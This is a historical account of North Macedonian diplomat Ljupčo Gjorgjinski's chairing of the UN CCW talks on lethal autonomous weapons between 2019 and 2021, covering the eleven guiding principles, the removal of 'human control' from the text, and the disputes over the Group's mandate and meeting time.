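# Ljupčo Gjorgjinski and the UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons, 2019–2021

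## The diplomat, the forum and the position in early 2019

Ljupčo Jivan Gjorgjinski is a diplomat from North Macedonia who twice chaired the United Nations talks on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action. The talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that bans or restricts particular weapons. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE, or the Group) has conducted them since 2017. Gjorgjinski chaired the Group in 2019, when states affirmed eleven guiding principles and agreed to work on a "normative and operational framework", and became chair again in late August 2020.

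Gjorgjinski chaired the talks for two separate terms between 2019 and 2021, with another chair in between. The treaty's members chose him for the first at their annual meeting of 21–23 November 2018, and he presided over the sessions that UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists for 25–29 March and 20–21 August 2019. Ambassador Jānis Kārkliņš of Latvia then chaired for most of 2020. A "Letter from the new Chair" dated 27 August 2020 marks the start of Gjorgjinski's second term. It is in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2020 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, an archive kept by a women's peace organisation. He opened the session on 21 September, where the US delegation thanked him for "stepping in" (*Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, 2020). The Chair's summary for 2020 is dated 19 April 2021, and Marc Pecsteen de Buytswerve of Belgium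 took over later that year.

Gjorgjinski's early career was mainly in internet policy and development, and had little to do with weapons. According to the Internet Governance Forum's short biography, *Gjorgjinski, Ljupco Jivan*, he advised Macedonia's president on information-society policy and prepared the country's position for the first World Summit on the Information Society, a UN conference on the internet and its governance. He then managed projects and taught in the internet governance programme of DiploFoundation, which trains diplomats. At the UN Development Programme in Macedonia he managed the national development plan for 2007–12, and later coordinated a programme involving three UN agencies, three ministries, a dozen municipalities and more than twenty non-governmental organisations. He moved to the foreign ministry after that.

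By late 2018 he was in Geneva as Minister Counsellor and chargé d'affaires ad interim, the official who runs a mission while it has no ambassador in post. Gill of India, who chaired the Group before him, was an ambassador, as were Kārkliņš and Pecsteen de Buytswerve.

He also worked on the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans germ weapons, and chaired its 2018 Meeting of States Parties (UNODA). It was the Eastern European group's turn to chair, under the rotation in a United Nations (2018) document. The meeting opened on 4 December, less than two weeks after the CCW's members had picked him for the autonomous weapons talks. *Meeting of States Parties opening day* (Guthrie, 2018) notes that he first gave the floor to Russia, which wanted to report that two of its diplomats had been stopped and searched at Geneva airport. The meeting ended shortly after midnight on the Friday.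 By then, according to Reaching Critical Will's *2018 Biological Weapons Convention Meeting of States Parties*, delegates had cut the substance of the report to a bare minimum. But they agreed on a Working Capital Fund, a pool of voluntary contributions to cover short-term gaps in the convention's budget. Gjorgjinski had written to them about the meeting's finances that September (UNODA, *News from 2018*, 2018). The CCW had money troubles too, and the annexes to the United Nations' *Final report* (2019) on its yearly meeting include terms of reference for a fund of the same name.

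Since leaving the chair, he has returned to DiploFoundation, now as a senior fellow working on science and technology. In June 2023 he was a guest speaker at a course on science diplomacy in Trieste, according to the World Academy of Sciences' *Paving the way for the future*. An undated InterAcademy Partnership biography, *Ljupčo Gjorgjinski*, says he works as a facilitator for the Biological Weapons Convention, on implementation and verification, and describes his time at the foreign ministry and the Geneva mission as past.

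### How the talks work

The CCW is a general treaty with separate protocols attached, each on a kind of weapon, such as Protocol III on incendiary weapons. States could make new law on autonomous weapons by adding another protocol, which is partly why the talks were held under the CCW.

The states that have joined the convention, called the High Contracting Parties, meet every year, usually in November. At that meeting they decide what the Group may discuss, how many days it will meet and who chairs it. About every five years they hold a larger Review Conference.

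*The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, by Moa Peldán Carlsson and Vincent Boulanin of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), explains that the Group is officially "open-ended", which means that the CCW's members may take part, as may other states as observers, international organisations and non-governmental organisations. Expert groups set up by the UN General Assembly, by contrast, are open only to UN member states. The yearly meetings draw a similar mix, and the United Nations' *Final report* (2017) for that November's meeting lists seven observer states, the International Committee of the Red Cross, and twelve campaign groups, charities and universities. Campaigners can therefore speak at the meetings, but they have no say in whether a text passes.

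The members name the chair in the same decision that sets the meeting days. At the end of 2016 they appointed Ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill of India, and a year later they kept him on for 2018 "without prejudice to the principle of geographical rotation". They first appointed Gjorgjinski at their November 2018 meeting. According to UNODA, Kārkliņš chaired that meeting. He later chaired the Group between Gjorgjinski's two periods as chair.

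The Group adopts texts by consensus, which means that a text passes only if no state objects to it. The members wrote this rule into the Group's instructions for 2018 and again for 2019, according to the United Nations' *Final report* (2019). States do not vote, and they can accept a text without liking it. But a single delegation can force the removal of a sentence or block the whole document by objecting.

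For example, the Review Conference had asked the chair of the November 2017 meeting, Ambassador Matthew Rowland of the United Kingdom, to consult on a new agenda item about the harm that conventional arms do to civilians, especially in populated areas. After consulting, Rowland presented a revised agenda, but there was no consensus on it, so the meeting used the version from August. Eighteen states still raised the subject under "Other matters", where it could not lead to a decision.

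The campaign group Reaching Critical Will called this practice "consensus-as-unanimity" in its account of the November 2019 meeting, and complained that a handful of states had once again reduced the results to the lowest common denominator. States can use the rule to obstruct procedure as well as wording. At a later yearly meeting, Russia objected to the participation of observers, and delegates had to hold the entire meeting informally and negotiate the final document behind closed doors, according to the group's *CCW meeting of high contracting parties concludes with lowest common denominator outcomes*. A serious argument for the rule is that it keeps the states that build these weapons in the talks, since a treaty that none of them joined would leave much of the problem unsolved. Laura Bruun's SIPRI account of the following year's talks, *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous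 weapon systems*, lists Australia, France, Israel, Japan and the United States among the states developing autonomous weapons.

A chair proposes the agenda and the programme of work, including the questions that delegates will spend their week answering, but has no vote and cannot overrule an objection. Gjorgjinski used this role in March 2019, when he put a list of questions to states about what makes a weapon autonomous. A chair can also circulate a non-paper, a draft with no official status, to find out what wording delegates will tolerate before anyone has to defend a position in public. Kārkliņš circulated one in March 2020.

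Informal meetings are another tool, and they matter most when official time is short. The members gave the Group seven days for 2019, and Gjorgjinski convened three more days of informal sessions. By Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin's count, this brought the total back to ten. Delegates can explore a compromise in informal sessions but cannot adopt it there.

Finally, a chair can write a summary of the discussions on his or her own authority, as Gill did in April 2018. UNODA's *Chair's summary of the discussion on Agenda item 6 (a)* (2018) covers the week's debates topic by topic. Because states do not adopt such a summary, the chair can include a majority view that one objection would have kept out of the official report. The drawback is that no state has agreed to the text.

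The Group must agree even on its agenda. In 2022 a later chair, Ambassador Flávio Soares Damico, opened a session on 7 March, and the Group met informally for the last three days of that week. It did not adopt its agenda until 25 July, at the second session (United Nations, 2022).

### From informal meetings to ten "possible" principles

CCW members began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014, at the first of three annual informal meetings of experts. The meetings could make recommendations but not negotiate, and they ended with states still far apart. When the Fifth Review Conference created the Group in December 2016, it gave the Group a very loose mandate, to "explore and agree on possible recommendations on options". Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin say the looseness was deliberate, because states still disagreed about what the problem was and therefore about what kind of remedy it needed.

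The Review Conference had planned ten days of talks for 2017, in two sessions. The first was to take place in April if the convention's budget was in order by 1 March, and otherwise in August. The Group met in neither month, and its first session took place on 13–17 November 2017.

That first session nonetheless ended with an agreed report. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS finalises report*, states concluded that international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies fully to all weapons systems, including any future LAWS, and that a state remains responsible for its decision to deploy a new weapon in war. They also agreed that the Group's work should not hold back civilian research on the same technologies, and that they needed to look more closely at how humans and machines interact.

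In 2018 Gill had the full ten days, and states spent much of the April meeting describing the weapons under discussion. They had no agreed definition of LAWS, and they still had none when Bruun wrote about the 2020 talks. The most useful common ground was the idea of critical functions, meaning selecting a target and attacking it. Machines that perform these functions themselves are the main concern, while weapons that only steer themselves or avoid obstacles cause little.

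The definition is more than a technical matter because it determines which weapons any future rule would cover. In an April 2018 working paper, Russia argued that the Group should address future systems with "advanced" artificial intelligence rather than highly automated weapons already in service. Under that definition, a ban would have very little effect on today's armed forces. A definition based only on critical functions could cover weapons that some states already own.

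The Group avoided the difficulty by agreeing on principles without agreeing on a definition. Its 2018 report contained ten "possible guiding principles". The first were that IHL applies fully and that humans remain responsible for decisions on the use of weapons, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. Under the other principles, states should keep such weapons within a responsible chain of command, check whether international law would prohibit a new weapon, and guard against hacking, theft by terrorists and proliferation. Designers and testers should assess risks, and policymakers should not talk about these technologies as if they were human. The list also included the principle that the CCW is an appropriate place to deal with the subject.

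Most of this either restated law that already bound states or described good practice, which helps explain why nobody blocked it. The word "possible" also left every government free to back out. Even so, the version states adopted a year later added only one paragraph, according to Article 36 (2019), a British campaign group named after the treaty article on reviewing new weapons.

Campaigners spoke fairly warmly of the Group's work at the time. On 22 November 2018 Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch told the yearly meeting that the Group had covered "significant ground", and thanked its chair for a substantive outcome (Wareham 2018, *Statement to the Convention on Conventional Weapons Meeting of High Contracting Parties*). She was speaking for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, then a coalition of 87 organisations in 49 countries that wanted a pre-emptive ban. Gjorgjinski inherited a list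 of principles that no state opposed from his predecessor, but the same meeting had cut the Group's official time for 2019 from ten days to seven, at Russia's insistence, according to SIPRI.

### The questions still open

Everyone accepted that IHL applied, but they disagreed about whether it was enough. Human Rights Watch (2020) later told the Group that the choice of a regulatory response depended on that question.

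Most of the argument concerns three rules of IHL. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Precautions in attack require those who plan and carry out an attack to verify their targets and limit harm to civilians. These rules apply to every weapon. One group of states, which according to Bruun included Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, therefore held that the task was to apply them well, chiefly through legal reviews before a weapon enters service. Others, including Brazil and Venezuela, thought the existing provisions inadequate.

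The central problem is that autonomy can make it harder for a person to apply the rules. Whether civilian harm is "excessive" depends on the particular situation, and someone who launches a weapon that later picks its own target may not know what that situation will be. Switzerland and the Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mostly developing states, pressed this point about predictability. A supporter of existing law can answer that the law already forbids commanders to use a weapon if they cannot foresee its effects well enough to make that judgement. This answer is sound as far as it goes, but it leaves each government to decide for itself how much foresight is enough.

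The other open question was what role people must keep in the use of force. Most states spoke of "human control". The United States objected that "control" could mean several things, some of them contradictory, and in a working paper of August 2018 it argued for "human judgement" instead. Its military directive requires designs that allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander who carefully decided to send out a weapon but could not call it back would satisfy a requirement of judgement but not a strict requirement of control.

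The answer to each question affects the answer to the other. If IHL already requires a commander to keep a certain degree of control, a new treaty would mostly clarify that duty. If it does not, states that want the duty have to draft it and persuade other states to accept it. The ten principles kept humans responsible for decisions to use weapons, but did not specify what a person must know, or be able to stop, to bear that responsibility.

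## The 2019 session and the eleven guiding principles

Gjorgjinski chaired five official days of talks in March 2019 and two in August. In the United Nations' *Chair's summary of the discussion of the 2019 Group of Governmental Experts* (2019), he explained that he left the general debate out of the programme because delegations had told him early in the year that they wanted a focused discussion between governments, aimed at an outcome. The 2018 session had begun with a general exchange of views (United Nations, 2018).

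Gjorgjinski kept the agenda items of the two previous years and added one on the challenges that autonomous weapons might pose to international humanitarian law. The idea came from the 2018 principles, where the phrase "potential challenges" to that law was already in the opening paragraph. The states that considered existing law sufficient had accepted the phrase, so they could not easily refuse to discuss it.

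He also put written questions to delegations on each subject. The first ones were about weapons already in service. He asked how far people take part in the use of force when a weapon can select and attack targets itself, and how armed forces make sure that someone is responsible. His examples included air defence systems, mines, "sentry" weapons and loitering weapons, which circle over an area until they find a target.

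Digital Watch's *UN GGE on LAWS* (2019) reports that, on the first morning, some delegations pushed strongly to shorten the discussion of the human element and to remove the chair's questions from the programme, arguing that the questions would take time away from substance. Others replied that everyone could decide for themselves when to take up a question, and that the human element needed more time. A proposed footnote explaining that the questions were the chair's own and did not need consensus also failed, because one delegation rejected it. The questions still guided the sessions that followed. Digital Watch reports that the next morning, for example, delegates discussed whether autonomy makes it harder for commanders to apply distinction, proportionality and precautions.

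Drafting started that same week. According to Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2019 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, delegates spent Thursday and part of Friday informally discussing summary documents, one for each subject. ICT4Peace, a foundation that took part, thought the only concrete progress in March was that the "Possible Guiding Principles" became "Guiding Principles". It also noticed that African delegations were largely absent, perhaps because a UN expert group on weapons in space was meeting at the same time.

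### Drafts and informal meetings

Between March and August Gjorgjinski circulated a series of non-papers containing draft conclusions. The one for the May meeting made each draft conclusion a sub-point of an existing principle. A delegate who disliked a sub-point therefore had to explain why it misread a principle their own government had accepted. For June he changed the structure and proposed some of the points as possible new principles. He thought both attempts showed that the new conclusions closely matched the principles, so the principles could serve as headings for later work. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2019 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists further drafts dated 9, 19 and 21 August.

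Delegates discussed these texts in informal sessions. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin count three days of sessions, but there are campaigners' statements from four dates. The first is the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Statement to CCW informal consultation, 15 May* (2019), and others followed on 28 June, 15 August and 19 August. Human Rights Watch (2019) counted more than 50 states in the room in June.

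France and some other delegations complained that the extra meetings took place outside the official agenda and without language support, so delegations did not have an equal opportunity to attend or to speak in the language they preferred. The complaint was fair, because delegates worked through the wording of the conclusions in these meetings, and a diplomat who has to argue about the difference between "control" and "judgement" in a second or third language is at a disadvantage.

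Acheson (2019) reports in *This cannot be kicked down the road any further* that the Russian delegation refused to join any of the informal consultations, then came to the August session with a long list of changes. Acheson was writing for Reaching Critical Will, which wants a ban, and had no sympathy for the Russian position. But the episode shows the limits of what Gjorgjinski could do with informal meetings. Under the consensus rule, a state that had not attended them could reopen every paragraph in August, even if fifty delegations had agreed in June.

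In *While a few countries control the CCW, we risk losing control*, Acheson (2019) says that Russia asked for new wording in every paragraph of the draft conclusions and recommendations, and that delegates followed the changes on a projected screen. The last meeting began on Wednesday 21 August and ended at 03:08 on Thursday. The Group adopted its report, which contained eleven principles, and the High Contracting Parties endorsed the principles at their November meeting.

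### What the principles do

Ten of the eleven principles are those of 2018, no longer labelled "possible", and (c) is new. Principles (a) to (d) are about law and responsibility. IHL applies fully (a), and humans stay responsible across a weapon's whole life cycle (b). Principle (c) concerns how people and machines work together, and under (d) states must ensure accountability, including through "a responsible chain of human command and control".

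Article 36's *Critical Commentary on the "Guiding Principles"* (2019), by Richard Moyes, reviews the principles one by one and finds little to praise. Moyes thought principle (a), which says that IHL applies to these weapons, added nothing because no state had ever argued otherwise. He thought it might even do some harm, because IHL governs armed conflict and the principles never mention human rights law, which matters when police or border guards use the same weapons.

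His objection to (d) is more fundamental. Someone in a chain of command can always be held accountable. But if an army authorises a weapon to operate with too much freedom, the commander at the end of the chain may be accountable for an outcome without being reasonably responsible for it. Moyes worried that armed forces would get used to this gap, until no one in particular was either responsible or accountable.

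Principle (e) deals with legal reviews of new weapons, (f) with safeguards against hacking, terrorists and proliferation, (g) with risk assessment, and (h) with how the technology might help uphold the law. Moyes pointed out that (e) repeats an existing treaty duty and that (f) could apply to any weapon. He was more hopeful about (g) because its loose wording could cover harm that builds up over many attacks, which IHL does not capture when it is applied to attacks one at a time.

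The last three principles set limits on the talks. Policymakers should not describe the technology in human terms (i), the talks should not hamper peaceful uses of autonomous technology (j), and the CCW is an appropriate framework for the subject (k). Moyes found (i) a useful reminder even for his own side, since campaigners sometimes say a machine cannot apply the proportionality rule, even though the rule binds people. He thought the fear behind (j) was exaggerated, because the ban on blinding laser weapons had clearly not held back civilian lasers. He also noted that (k) calls the CCW "an" appropriate framework, which leaves states free to take the matter elsewhere.

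### Principle (c), clause by clause

The new principle has two sentences and comes closer than any other on the list to addressing what people must do. An invented case, involving a weapon similar to the loitering weapons in Gjorgjinski's questions, helps show how far it goes. A commander sends the weapon to attack enemy radars within a set area for six hours. The weapon flies over the area, searches for radar signals and dives on any source that matches its list.

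Human–machine interaction "may take various forms" under the principle's opening clause, and states can implement it at various stages of a weapon's life. In the example, it includes engineers deciding which signals the weapon will recognise, testers finding out how often it makes mistakes, and the commander choosing the area and the six hours. An operator watching the flight on a screen would also count, but the clause doesn't require one.

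Under the principle, the interaction "should ensure" that any use of the weapon complies with international law, and IHL in particular. This gives the principle some force. If a civilian airport inside the area has radar that sends out signals like those on the list, someone must have found this out and dealt with it, for example by moving the boundary or programming an exclusion. A commander who sends the weapon into an area that nobody has examined has not met the standard. The principle's force is limited, however, because the verb is "should" and IHL already includes a duty to verify targets.

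Under the second sentence, states should decide the "quality and extent" of the interaction by weighing several factors, including the "operational context", meaning the setting in which they use the weapon, and the characteristics and capabilities of the whole system. For the radar weapon, context includes whether the area is open sea or a city, and how much may change there in six hours. Characteristics include how well it tells one radar from another and whether anyone can call it back. The factors combine, so a simple weapon over an empty sea might need less supervision than a sophisticated one over a town.

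Moyes saw a problem with the phrase "operational context". It could mean the circumstances of a particular mission, which would require someone to look at the actual area on the day. It could also mean something as broad as "at sea", which a government could decide years in advance.

The largest question that (c) leaves open is whether a human must supervise a weapon while it operates. Some delegations wanted direct human control while a weapon is in use, and several thought that control depended on being able to intervene after activation. Others observed that many weapons already in service do not allow real-time supervision, and that every weapon reaches a point after which nobody can intervene. Both observations are correct, but they do not establish how long the period without intervention may be allowed to last. That period is seconds for an artillery shell but could be six hours for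 the radar weapon.

Supervision can also be hard to provide. In a working paper issued that August, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC 2019) said that an operator needs awareness of the situation, enough time to intervene, and a means of doing so, such as a communication link. An enemy who has radars to protect will probably try to jam the link. If live supervision were compulsory, the commander might be unable to use the weapon. Under principle (c), the commander can argue that a tight boundary and a short flight are enough.

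Several delegations regarded limits on duration, range and autonomous functions as relevant to whether a use would be lawful, but (c) contains no such limits. It does not adopt the view, also recorded in the United Nations summary, that a human judgement must be reasonably close in time to the attack to remain valid. If a bus full of refugees parks beside the radar in the fifth hour, the commander's judgement about civilian harm is out of date, but (c) provides no way to determine whether it was already too old after one hour.

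This is close to circular, because states must provide as much human involvement as the law requires, but they disagreed about how much that is. Moyes called the paragraph a useful addition, "but only as a placeholder for more substantial work elsewhere", which seems about right.

### Whether the law is enough, and whether machines would follow it better

The United States and the United Kingdom argued in March that there was no empirical evidence of shortcomings in existing law. Russia argued similarly in its paper that existing law already ruled out indiscriminate or disproportionate use of such weapons, and that a person planning the operation would still decide whether and how to use them.

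The states that wanted more criticized the main tool of this approach, the legal review of new weapons. Austria objected that each state conducts reviews at its own discretion, so they do nothing to build an international standard. The International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons, a group of scientists, added that functions based on machine learning are difficult to review. The European Union and the Netherlands took a middle position, asking for more openness about reviews and more sharing of good practice.

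Human Rights Watch made the broader argument that LAWS would violate both the "principles of humanity" and the "dictates of the public conscience." It relied on the Martens clause, a long-standing rule that these still apply where no treaty covers a case.

The argument about missing evidence is weaker than it sounds, because nobody should expect a record of violations by weapons that hardly anyone has used. Austria's objection is stronger because it does not depend on predictions. Even if every government reviewed its weapons honestly, two could reach opposite conclusions about the same weapon, and neither would have to explain why.

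Delegates disagreed about whether autonomy would help or hurt compliance. Russia said it would make weapons more accurate and reduce unintended strikes on civilians, and the United States also expected greater precision. Brazil, Chile and Pakistan thought such weapons would undermine the law, and Brazil warned that they could dilute "the very concept of accountability". Some delegations pointed to biased data and to machine-learning systems whose workings nobody can inspect. Several feared that governments would resort to force more readily if fewer of their own soldiers were at risk. An opposing view was that a force is under less pressure to shoot back when it has no casualties to avenge and no crew to defend.

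These arguments partly address different questions. A weapon could hit the right target more often than a human pilot and still leave nobody answerable when it hits the wrong one. Moyes made a different point about principle (h), which mainly reflects the American position. He argued that the states behind it would not usually admit that their forces have trouble complying with the law today, so it is unclear what problem the technology is supposed to solve. He accepted that new technology might reduce the risk to civilians compared with existing weapons, and thought the principle should have been about that.

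### Russia's objection in August

In March most delegations had agreed that the Group should concentrate on autonomy in the critical functions. They also accepted that autonomy is a spectrum, with no clear line between semi-autonomous and fully autonomous weapons. India wanted to treat the ability to learn, or to redefine a mission independently, as a key characteristic, but Costa Rica and Peru found this too restrictive. According to Digital Watch's *UN GGE on LAWS*, lethality was among the most contested elements. The radar weapon, for example, aims at equipment but could easily kill the crew.

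In the late-night session in August, Russia repeatedly insisted that autonomy was not a key characteristic of LAWS. It argued that autonomy is not necessarily a problem and that many existing weapons have it. This frustrated other delegations, and Acheson called the position "rather surreal".

Russia's conclusion does not follow from its premises, though the premises were true and Gjorgjinski's own list of existing weapons supported the second. A characteristic can define a category even if some members of the category are harmless, and the other delegations were concerned with autonomy in selecting and attacking targets, not with autopilots. The objection makes more sense as a defence of weapons already in service. Russia's March paper had said that existing automated systems should not be put in a special category requiring restrictions or bans, and those systems are less likely to be restricted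 if fewer rules apply to autonomy as such.

### The removal of "human control"

The dispute over "human control" had more effect on the report. The Group's earlier reports had used the term, and most states still wanted it. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin write that it disappeared as a stand-alone phrase because the US delegation insisted. Acheson writes that France, Russia and the United Kingdom also objected, particularly to including it in the new principle.

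The United States still objected that the term had too many meanings. Russia called the notion subjective and open to politicisation. Australia worried about the word because it used "control" more broadly, to mean a whole system of design, training, orders and legal checks that directs a weapon from its conception onwards. Some delegations added that a weapon could cause problems even under full human control, so control was the wrong thing to measure.

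France's position was odd, as Acheson noted. Earlier that year its armed forces minister had said publicly that France would not entrust life-and-death decisions to a machine that escaped any form of human control.

Austria, Brazil, Chile, Costa Rica, Ecuador and South Africa tried and failed to restore the phrase to the text, and Brazil and Costa Rica were prominent critics of the decision. Belgium, Ireland, Luxembourg and the United Kingdom had offered substitutes such as "human supervision", "human involvement" and "human authority". The Group settled on "human–machine interaction" as the general term, and the report refers to "elements of control and judgement" that need more discussion. Principle (d) still contains the words "human command and control", but there they describe a military hierarchy and do not commit anyone to controlling a weapon in flight.

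The American objection has some merit, because delegates meant different things by "control". But "human–machine interaction" is no clearer. It describes any contact between a person and a machine, including pressing a button and walking away, so it does not even suggest a standard. In the early hours of Thursday the US delegation said it was open to discussing human control in future, and Austria, Germany, Brazil and Chile replied that they expected it to be a key focus the following year.

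### How others judged the result

Acheson blamed the consensus rule first, but also criticised the way Gjorgjinski ran the final days. When states attacked the passages on legal reviews, he defended them as widely supported. According to Acheson, "human control" had at least as much support but was removed early. Nobody had objected to a passage on how biased data could amplify gender and racial bias, but it was also dropped from the draft, and Ireland and South Africa got no real answer when they asked why.

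The first comparison is somewhat unfair to him. A chair cannot keep a phrase that the United States will not accept, even if many others want it. The complaint about bias is harder to answer if, as Acheson says, no state had opposed the passage. Gjorgjinski did put almost the same words into his own summary in November, which he could issue without anyone's consent.

The European Union gave the most developed defence of the principles. In a statement of 20 August, *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2019), it said that they were meant to guide how states act, and encouraged governments to take them into account in national policy. Many governments would try to describe how they did so in their national commentaries of 2020. The European Union hoped to add principles, above all on human–machine interaction, and to put the existing ones into practice. It also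 praised Gjorgjinski's "innovative approach", but said that the year's meeting time had not been sufficient. In November the Red Cross thanked him for "successfully guiding" the work and welcomed the new principle (ICRC 2019).

France and Germany saw the principles as the basis for a political declaration. In September 2019 their foreign ministers and others endorsed one through the Alliance for Multilateralism, a group of states that the two countries led. The declaration called on states to promote the eleven principles worldwide and expand them. The case for this approach is reasonable, since Russia and the United States rarely accept the same text in this field, and governments can start applying this one without waiting for a treaty.

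Moyes replied that the declaration let France and Germany say they had delivered what they had promised, although the content of the principles was the same as before. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had told Gjorgjinski in June that more guiding principles, or anything else short of new international law, would be "completely insufficient". By mid-August, according to Human Rights Watch (2019), the campaign had grown to 113 organisations in 57 countries.

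## The two-year mandate and the chair's own proposals

States' goals for the 2019 talks ranged from a complete ban to no new rules. On 27 March Gjorgjinski asked delegations to compare four options: a legally binding instrument, a political declaration, guidelines or a code of conduct, and better use of existing law, including weapons reviews. According to Digital Watch, he noted in his questions that these were "not necessarily mutually exclusive". Some governments wanted more than one. Argentina, for example, supported a ban, and its working paper that year was a questionnaire about how states review new weapons.

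Supporters of a legally binding instrument were open to either a new CCW protocol or a separate treaty. *Report on Activities* (Wareham and Kantack, 2020) lists 30 states that had called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons by late October 2019, including Austria, Brazil, Mexico and Pakistan. It lists China with the qualification that it wanted to ban only the use of these weapons, not their development or production. That month China told the UN General Assembly that states should first agree on a definition, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *High-level concerns on killer robots at UN* (2019). States had failed to agree on one for five years, so a treaty on China's terms could have been a long way off. In November 2026, the UN Secretary-General was still urging states to move towards negotiating a treaty (Global Issues, *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for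 ‘killer robots’*, 2026).

Some delegations wanted a moratorium on developing and using the weapons in the meantime. Sri Lanka suggested that each state able to build them declare a national moratorium. National moratoriums would not need consensus, but only governments already willing to stop would declare them.

France and Germany wanted a political declaration, which might later lead to a code of conduct. Italy and Spain also favoured a declaration, and Ireland and Switzerland supported the idea in November. A declaration might attract governments that would never sign a treaty. Egypt made the main objection, telling the General Assembly in October that voluntary norms on military artificial intelligence, cyberspace and outer space were only interim steps and could not provide enough security in the long term.

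Other proposals were for better weapons reviews, with states sharing good practice or reporting to a yearly CCW review. In the March session one delegation, evidently the American one because it cited Department of Defense rules, defended reviews by describing tests of a radar that directs artillery fire at the source of enemy mortar attacks. The radar found targets well but had trouble telling mortars from shells and sometimes gave false alarms. A review can find such faults, but the government that owns the weapon still decides how many mistakes are tolerable. Another delegation argued that existing law had not been enough to deal with cluster munitions before states banned them by treaty, so it was unlikely to be enough for weapons that were still unknown.

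Portugal made the only new proposal of the year. It wanted the Group to write a non-binding document compiling the international law that already applied, along with good practices. The model was the Montreux Document of 2008, which does this for private military companies in armed conflict. Such a document could help governments with little legal expertise. But states disagreed about what existing law required of a commander, and they would have had to settle that first.

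Australia, Israel, Russia and the United States thought no further legal measures were necessary. Russia told the General Assembly in October that there were no working models of LAWS, so states could not agree on their basic characteristics. Two months earlier it had argued that many existing weapons already had autonomy. The two statements are compatible only under Russia's definition of LAWS as weapons more advanced than any in service.

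### A phrase every camp could accept

The Group could not agree on any of these options in August, so it settled on working on "aspects of the normative and operational framework" for the technology. States with opposed aims could accept this because each could interpret the phrase to fit its own preference. A norm may be binding or voluntary, and "operational" can cover anything armed forces do in practice, such as testing and training. The "framework" could already exist or still have to be written by states.

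Governments soon used the phrase in different ways. In October, Finland said it wanted an "effective normative framework" that every party would adopt by consensus, and Bulgaria wanted one covering production, use and transfer. Switzerland spoke of measures to clarify the framework "governing these weapons", which implied that one already existed. Maya Brehm of Article 36 used the phrase for something much stronger. In *Struggling for meaning at the CCW*, Brehm called for legal rules that would include a ban on anti-personnel systems, and was willing to see states negotiate them outside the CCW. Brehm also observed that the mandate left room for "initiatives pointing in radically different directions".

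Gjorgjinski called the wording "a hard-won space for consensus among many policy options", but the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots told the General Assembly that commitments to vague "normative frameworks" were "diplomatic treading water". Both descriptions are fair, because the wording kept everyone in the talks but also allowed them to spend two years disagreeing about whether anything needed to be written.

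### The dispute over "development"

The Group had agreed to clarify and consider the framework, but not to develop it. States can clarify existing law without adding to it, while "development" implies that the law is missing something. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin report that Gjorgjinski and many states wanted the word "development" in the mandate. Russia replied that the Group had no right to change its own mandate and that the Review Conference should decide in 2021.

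The first part of Russia's argument was reasonable, since the Group takes its instructions from the CCW's members and had left the decision to them in August. The second part was much weaker, because the two years of work that the word was supposed to guide would be over by the time of the Review Conference.

The word "development" did not commit any state to a treaty. France opposed new international law on these weapons, yet it joined Germany in promoting the September declaration, which endorsed "developing a normative framework". At least 16 other foreign ministers signed the declaration.

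Gjorgjinski argued for the word in his Chair's summary, issued on 8 November, five days before the High Contracting Parties met. He "strongly encouraged" them to accept all three terms, reported strong momentum towards consensus, and answered Russia by saying that the wording was fully in line with the 2016 mandate.

Gjorgjinski had left his post in Geneva by then, and according to the United Nations' *Rapport final* (2019), the French text of the meeting's official report, he presented the Group's work in a video message. North Macedonia took part in the debate that followed. According to Wareham and Kantack, the country first publicly stated its views on these weapons at that meeting.

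Most states that spoke on the issue supported "development", and the meeting included the word. The Group was now to make recommendations on the "clarification, consideration and development" of parts of the framework. This was still several steps away from negotiating a treaty, because the Group could only recommend, every state had to agree to the recommendations, and the members would then consider them "as appropriate". The decision also required the work to follow the 2016 mandate, so Russia could still maintain that nothing fundamental had changed.

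That may have helped Russia accept the word, but delegates settled the final text in private, in small rooms without interpreters or campaigners. Acheson (2019), in *The CCW is still standing, but to what end?*, called this unprecedented and reported that several governments had objected.

The Arms Control Association reported that the members could not agree to begin a formal process of creating a legal instrument, so states that wanted a treaty had reason to be disappointed. Brazil had already complained in October that the August report fell short of the clear negotiating mandate it wanted. Some delegations and campaigners warned that without major progress by 2021 they might take the subject elsewhere, perhaps to the General Assembly or to a separate process like the one that produced the 2008 ban on cluster munitions.

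Austria and Ireland, for example, had recently started separate talks on explosive weapons in populated areas, and Ireland held its first consultation on 18 November, three days after the CCW meeting ended. But Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin pointed out that a separate process on autonomous weapons would need a state to lead it and pay for it, and it was unclear which state would do so.

### Twenty days or thirty

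The August session had also failed to settle how long the Group should meet. Almost all states wanted 30 days over 2020 and 2021, because they thought the seven official days of 2019 had been too few. Russia alone opposed an increase. It wanted 20 days, which it said would be enough, and cited the CCW's poor finances.

The members agreed on ten days of talks in 2020 and ten to twenty in 2021, with the exact number for 2021 to be decided at their 2020 meeting. The official report confirms the figures given in the accounts by Acheson and by Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin. It also includes the condition that the meetings would take place only if the convention's finances allowed, which neither account mentions.

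The mandate therefore allowed between the 20 days Russia wanted and the 30 everyone else wanted. The members would have to choose the number by consensus a year later, so Russia could object again.

The shortage of money was real. At the same meeting, states told the UN secretariat to keep yearly spending below its average collection rate for contributions over the previous three years. They also asked members two full years in arrears to explain why. But Russia's claim that ten days a year would be enough was harder to defend after 2019, when states had met for ten days, including informal ones, without settling either the mandate or the meeting time.

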